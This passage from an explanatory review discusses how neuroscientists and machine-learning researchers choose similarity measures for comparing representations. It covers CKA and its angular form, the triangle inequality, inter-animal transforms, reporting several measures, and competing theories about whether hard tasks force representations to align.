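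## Is there a principled way to choose a measure?

Even with good stimuli, researchers still have to choose a measure. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tried to settle the choice by asking which differences between representations a measure should ignore. Researchers have since proposed other grounds for choosing, such as the mathematics of distance, the variation between real brains, and the purpose of the comparison. A 2026 theory implies that the choice should hardly matter for hard enough tasks.

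### Should a measure be a true distance?

In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and two colleagues argued that a measure of dissimilarity should be a metric, the mathematical term for a true distance. A metric d satisfies three conditions for any systems X, Y and Z:

- d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent, meaning that they differ only in ways the measure ignores, such as a rotation
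- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X)
- d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

The last condition, the triangle inequality, means that the distance between two systems is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Clustering depends on this condition. If brain areas X and Y are both close to Z, a clustering algorithm will tend to put all three in one group, which makes little sense if X and Y can still be far apart.

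One minus linear CKA violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two systems be no longer than a route through a third. Suppose system A responds only to whether a picture shows a dog or a truck, system C only to whether the object faces left or right, and system B to both equally strongly. CKA is 0.707 between A and B, 0.707 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The dissimilarities are therefore 0.293, 0.293 and 1, so the route from A to C through B is 0.586, shorter than the direct distance of 1.

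Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes this. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, so its arccosine is that angle, known as angular CKA. In the example the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, so the two smaller angles add up to the largest. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes angular CKA as the length of an arc on a sphere whose points are centered Gram matrices of size 1. System B lies halfway along the shortest arc from A to C.

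The proof that angles obey the triangle inequality is short. Let x, y and z be the three Gram matrices, each scaled to size 1, with angle α between x and z and angle β between z and y. Split x and y into a part along z and a part perpendicular to it:

x = z cos α + u sin α

y = z cos β + v sin β

Here u and v have size 1, so their inner product is at least −1. The inner product of x and y is therefore

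cos α cos β + ⟨u, v⟩ sin α sin β ≥ cos α cos β − sin α sin β = cos(α + β)

A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between x and y is at most α + β.

Violations also occur in real data, though how often depends on the dataset. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that 14 of the 1,128 pairs violated the triangle inequality under RSA with Spearman correlation. One minus the Procrustes cosine violated it in 17 of those pairs, and in about 10 per cent of 100,000 pairs of artificial networks. With a proper metric, the team could place the mouse regions in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions while distorting 95 per cent of the distances by no more than about 5 per cent. They then used each region's position in that space to predict its place in the anatomical hierarchy.

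The metric conditions help little with ranking models. The angle always falls as CKA rises, so angular CKA and CKA rank models identically by their similarity to a given brain. Angular CKA also misses the same differences between systems that CKA misses. In one comparison, CKA was 0.995 even though one system lacked all information about direction, and the corresponding angle is only 5.7 degrees out of a possible 90. The conditions also don't single out one measure, since angular CKA, Procrustes distance and soft matching distance all satisfy them and can still give conflicting results. Williams and colleagues warn that geometry may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses.

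### Letting real brains set the mapping

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Yamins and colleagues base their choice of measure on the differences between animals. A measure that required one-to-one matching of neurons would fail even between two people, because the estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary between people by a factor of two. If any mapping were allowed, almost everything would match. They propose the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's brain area onto another's as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. They then use it to map the model to the brain and the brain to the model, as they would with two brains.

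Nobody knows how to search every possible set of functions, so one team tested familiar mappings against two criteria. A good mapping should predict activity in the same brain area of another subject, and it should distinguish that area from others.

They began with copies of an image network trained from different random seeds. Ridge regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well. But the inputs to each layer's nonlinear step were almost linearly related across copies. The nonlinear step bent each unit's response separately, which disturbed the relation, and the next layer's weights largely restored it. The team named this alternation "zippering" and built a mapping around it:

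predicted response = σ( B σ⁻¹(x) + c ), where σ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ)

The zippering mapping undoes the nonlinear step σ, applies a fitted linear map (B and c), and then reapplies σ. It predicted the other copy's responses much better than regression did. A far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million images did not do substantially better, which suggests that the zippering mapping's accuracy was already close to the maximum possible.

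An approximate version of the mapping again beat ridge regression in 31 mice but not in human brain scans, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the effect of the nonlinear step to be detectable. Soft matching made the least accurate predictions in all three populations.

The most contested result concerns specificity, the ability to tell one area from another. Studies such as Avitan and Golan's had suggested that more flexible mappings predict better but identify the right model less well. Thobani and colleagues argue that there is no inherent trade-off, because a mapping that fails to recognise the same area in two subjects is not specific either. They scored specificity as

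s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b is the average dissimilarity to different areas. The zippering mapping scored higher than both ridge regression and soft matching in the simulated networks, while ridge regression scored highest in people.

This formula favours accurate prediction. Suppose a strict mapping gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, and a flexible one gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, but the specificity scores are 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.50. Wu and colleagues used d′, which instead divides the gap by the spread of the scores. Soft matching scored higher than regression on d′, although their regression had no penalty, which probably hurt it. So the finding that prediction and specificity can go together depends partly on the definition of specificity. The finding also concerns telling brain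 areas apart, which is easier than telling apart two good models of the same area.

Mapping in both directions is the more useful part of the proposal for ranking models. Thobani and colleagues tested networks trained so that neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring cells in visual cortex do. Regression from the models to human brain scans hardly distinguished these networks from ordinary ones. Regression from the scans to the models separated them clearly, and the networks with this arrangement scored higher. This second direction exposes features that the model has and the brain lacks, but it also penalises a model for features that the brain has and the recordings missed. The paper leaves the effect of sampling only some neurons to future work.

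Their two-way score is symmetric, but it need not be a metric. In the example of kind and direction, B predicts A perfectly and A explains half of B's variance, so their average score is 0.75 and their dissimilarity is 0.25. The same holds for B and C, while A and C have a dissimilarity of 1. The dissimilarities between A and B and between B and C add up to only 0.5, which again violates the triangle inequality. A researcher clustering many systems therefore has a reason to avoid this score, even if it is a fair way to compare one model with one brain.

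### Choosing by purpose

The two proposals so far are attempts to find properties that a measure should have in any study. In The Transmitter, Williams points out that the predictive and geometric approaches answer different questions and that neither is wrong. The table extends this point to four common questions.

| Question | Suitable measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model predict this neuron's response to a new image? | Ridge regression, tested on held-out images | Whether the model also has many features that the brain lacks |
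| Do both systems arrange the stimuli in the same way? | Procrustes distance or debiased CKA | Whether their individual units have the same tuning |
| Do their individual units have the same tuning? | Soft matching | Whether later stages use those units in the same way |
| Do both systems make the same decisions? | Comparison of their errors, or decision variable correlation | Whether they reach those decisions in the same way |

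For questions about behaviour, the researcher also has to decide how fine a distinction matters. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two systems are similar on a detailed task, they are also similar on any coarser task derived from it. Two systems that agree about a dog's breed must agree about whether it is a terrier, but two systems that agree it is a terrier may disagree about its breed. Testing the finest distinction that matters to the study is therefore safer. In their framework, the strongest kind of similarity is agreement about the whole input, which guarantees agreement on every task derived from it. A high CKA score does not guarantee this, as the system without any information about direction showed.

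Knowing the purpose of a comparison narrows the choice of measure but doesn't settle it. Two researchers who both care about geometry would still have to decide how much small components matter before choosing between CKA and angular Procrustes. A harder problem is that many neuroscientists want to know whether a model works in the same way as the brain, and no row of the table provides a way to determine that.

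Williams replies that comparisons can supply clues to a mechanism without measuring it. In the 1960s, biologists found that species with a thicker renal medulla, the inner region of the kidney, could produce more concentrated urine. The correlation helped confirm and refine the theory of how kidneys concentrate urine, though nobody would have treated medulla thickness as a score for how well a kidney works.

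### Reporting several measures

Williams concludes that no single measure can capture the similarity of two brains, or of a brain and a model, and that neuroscientists should report several. He objects in particular to ranking models on a single leaderboard and to inventing measures that barely differ from existing ones. Reporting several measures is compatible with his argument for metrics, since all of them can be true distances.

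Disagreement between measures can be informative. If regression gives a high score and Procrustes a low one, the model probably contains the brain's features but in different proportions. Averaging the two scores would hide this, as would fusing several measures into one, even if the fused score separates known groups well.

Having more measures to choose from gives researchers more chances to find a result that favours their model. If five independent measures each had a 5 per cent chance of favouring a model by luck, at least one would do so 23 per cent of the time. Similarity measures are correlated, so the actual figure would be lower, but researchers also choose layers, stimuli and preprocessing, which gives them more chances. A public leaderboard with a fixed measure prevents researchers from switching measures after seeing the results.

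Reporting only one measure does not remove the problem if the researcher tried others first. Huh and colleagues disclosed that they had tried CKA before settling on nearest neighbours, so readers could judge how much the choice mattered. The best protection is to name the measures and the main comparison before running the analysis, and then to report every result. Williams's article does not discuss selective reporting, but his proposal is compatible with this approach.

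The measures should also differ in what they ignore, or their agreement will mean little. But measures that are closer mathematically don't always agree more in practice. *Contravariance Theory* cites results from Soni and colleagues in which ridge regression and RSA scores correlated at 0.73 across a set of models, while RSA and CKA, which are much closer mathematically, correlated at 0.64.

### When should the measures agree?

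In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field should stop looking for the right measure, because their results make the question "a bit moot". The theory formalises a 2024 proposal by Cao and Yamins that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to perform it, so two systems that perform a hard task well should resemble each other.

The theory distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match apart from their scale. Weak alignment does not normally imply strong alignment, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that it does when two neighbouring layers are both weakly aligned and the task uses every unit's nonlinear step.

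The reason is easiest to see with ReLU, a common nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. As the input to a unit crosses zero, the unit's output suddenly changes slope. A reversible linear map cannot remove this kink or move it to different stimuli. If the two networks still match linearly after the nonlinear step, each kink in one must coincide with a kink in the other, and so the units must match too. When the task doesn't need every unit, the guarantee is

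share of units matched ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that design needs to perform the task equally well. If a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 per cent of them must match.

Another theorem extends this to whole networks. If two networks have no redundant units and their final layers are weakly aligned, their earlier layers are almost always strongly aligned. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights, although nobody has shown that training avoids them.

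RSA and CKA do not fit this picture without a correction. As the two systems with signals A and B in opposite proportions showed, unequal numbers of copies can pull the scores of two networks apart even when both compute the same function. Yamins and Nayebi correct for this by counting each distinct, necessary unit once and giving all of them equal strength. If fⱼ is the list of unit j's responses to the stimuli, and there are m such units, the corrected similarity table is

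R = (1/m) Σ fⱼfⱼᵀ / ‖fⱼ‖²

With a correction for duplicate units, two networks that differ only in how many copies of each unit they have get identical tables, so their RSA and CKA scores both equal 1. An alternative correction gives more weight to units that later layers read out strongly.

Either correction requires knowing which units are redundant, and the alternative also requires knowing the outgoing weights. Researchers can inspect both in an artificial network but not in a typical brain recording. The correction also removes information that some studies aim to measure, such as how much of a brain area responds to faces, and it cannot recover features that the electrodes missed.

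### Does function limit geometry?

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) dispute the inference that hard tasks lead to similar representations. They studied networks with one hidden layer and catalogued ways to change the weights without changing the output for any input. All of these changes affect the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing those operations.

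In one demonstration, researchers took a two-unit network that solved a simple logic problem and added a unit whose output no later unit used. After they copied and rescaled this unit, the network's table of similarities came to resemble that of a network computing a different function, even though it still computed the original function.

The range of possible RSA scores grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. For ReLU networks tested on high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, scores against any brain or model can range from almost −1 to almost 1. With 100 photographs, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach this range. Theiss and colleagues conclude that a harder task need not narrow the range of solutions if networks grow along with their tasks.

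These results show that such networks are possible, but ordinary training may never produce them. Theiss and colleagues also show that if a network computes its function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, then under certain conditions the redundant features disappear and only one geometry remains. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this geometry, though they may not reach it.

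The two papers therefore agree on much of the mathematics, and Yamins and Nayebi adopt the analysis of redundant features in their correction. The papers disagree about how much redundancy real networks contain. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs while still using most of the units in each layer, and they cite the continued gains from larger language models as a sign that extra capacity is useful. But those gains don't show how many units a layer needs. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring this directly, for example by removing units or narrowing a layer and retraining.

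Existing results give some reason for doubt. In simulations by Thobani and colleagues, soft matching did poorly even between networks that differed only in their random seeds, when it should have done well if those networks were strongly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the mismatch as variation that the task does not need and that the next layer removes. That may be right, but the choice of measure then still matters for networks as researchers find them.

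The theory also predicts that, among networks that perform well, ridge regression should track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but their models included untrained networks, to which the theory does not apply. In the ReSi benchmark, which used trained networks, CKA predicted output differences better than linear regression did for both BERT and ResNet18. This is weak evidence against the prediction because each comparison included so few models. A larger test would have to include the corrected versions of RSA and CKA.
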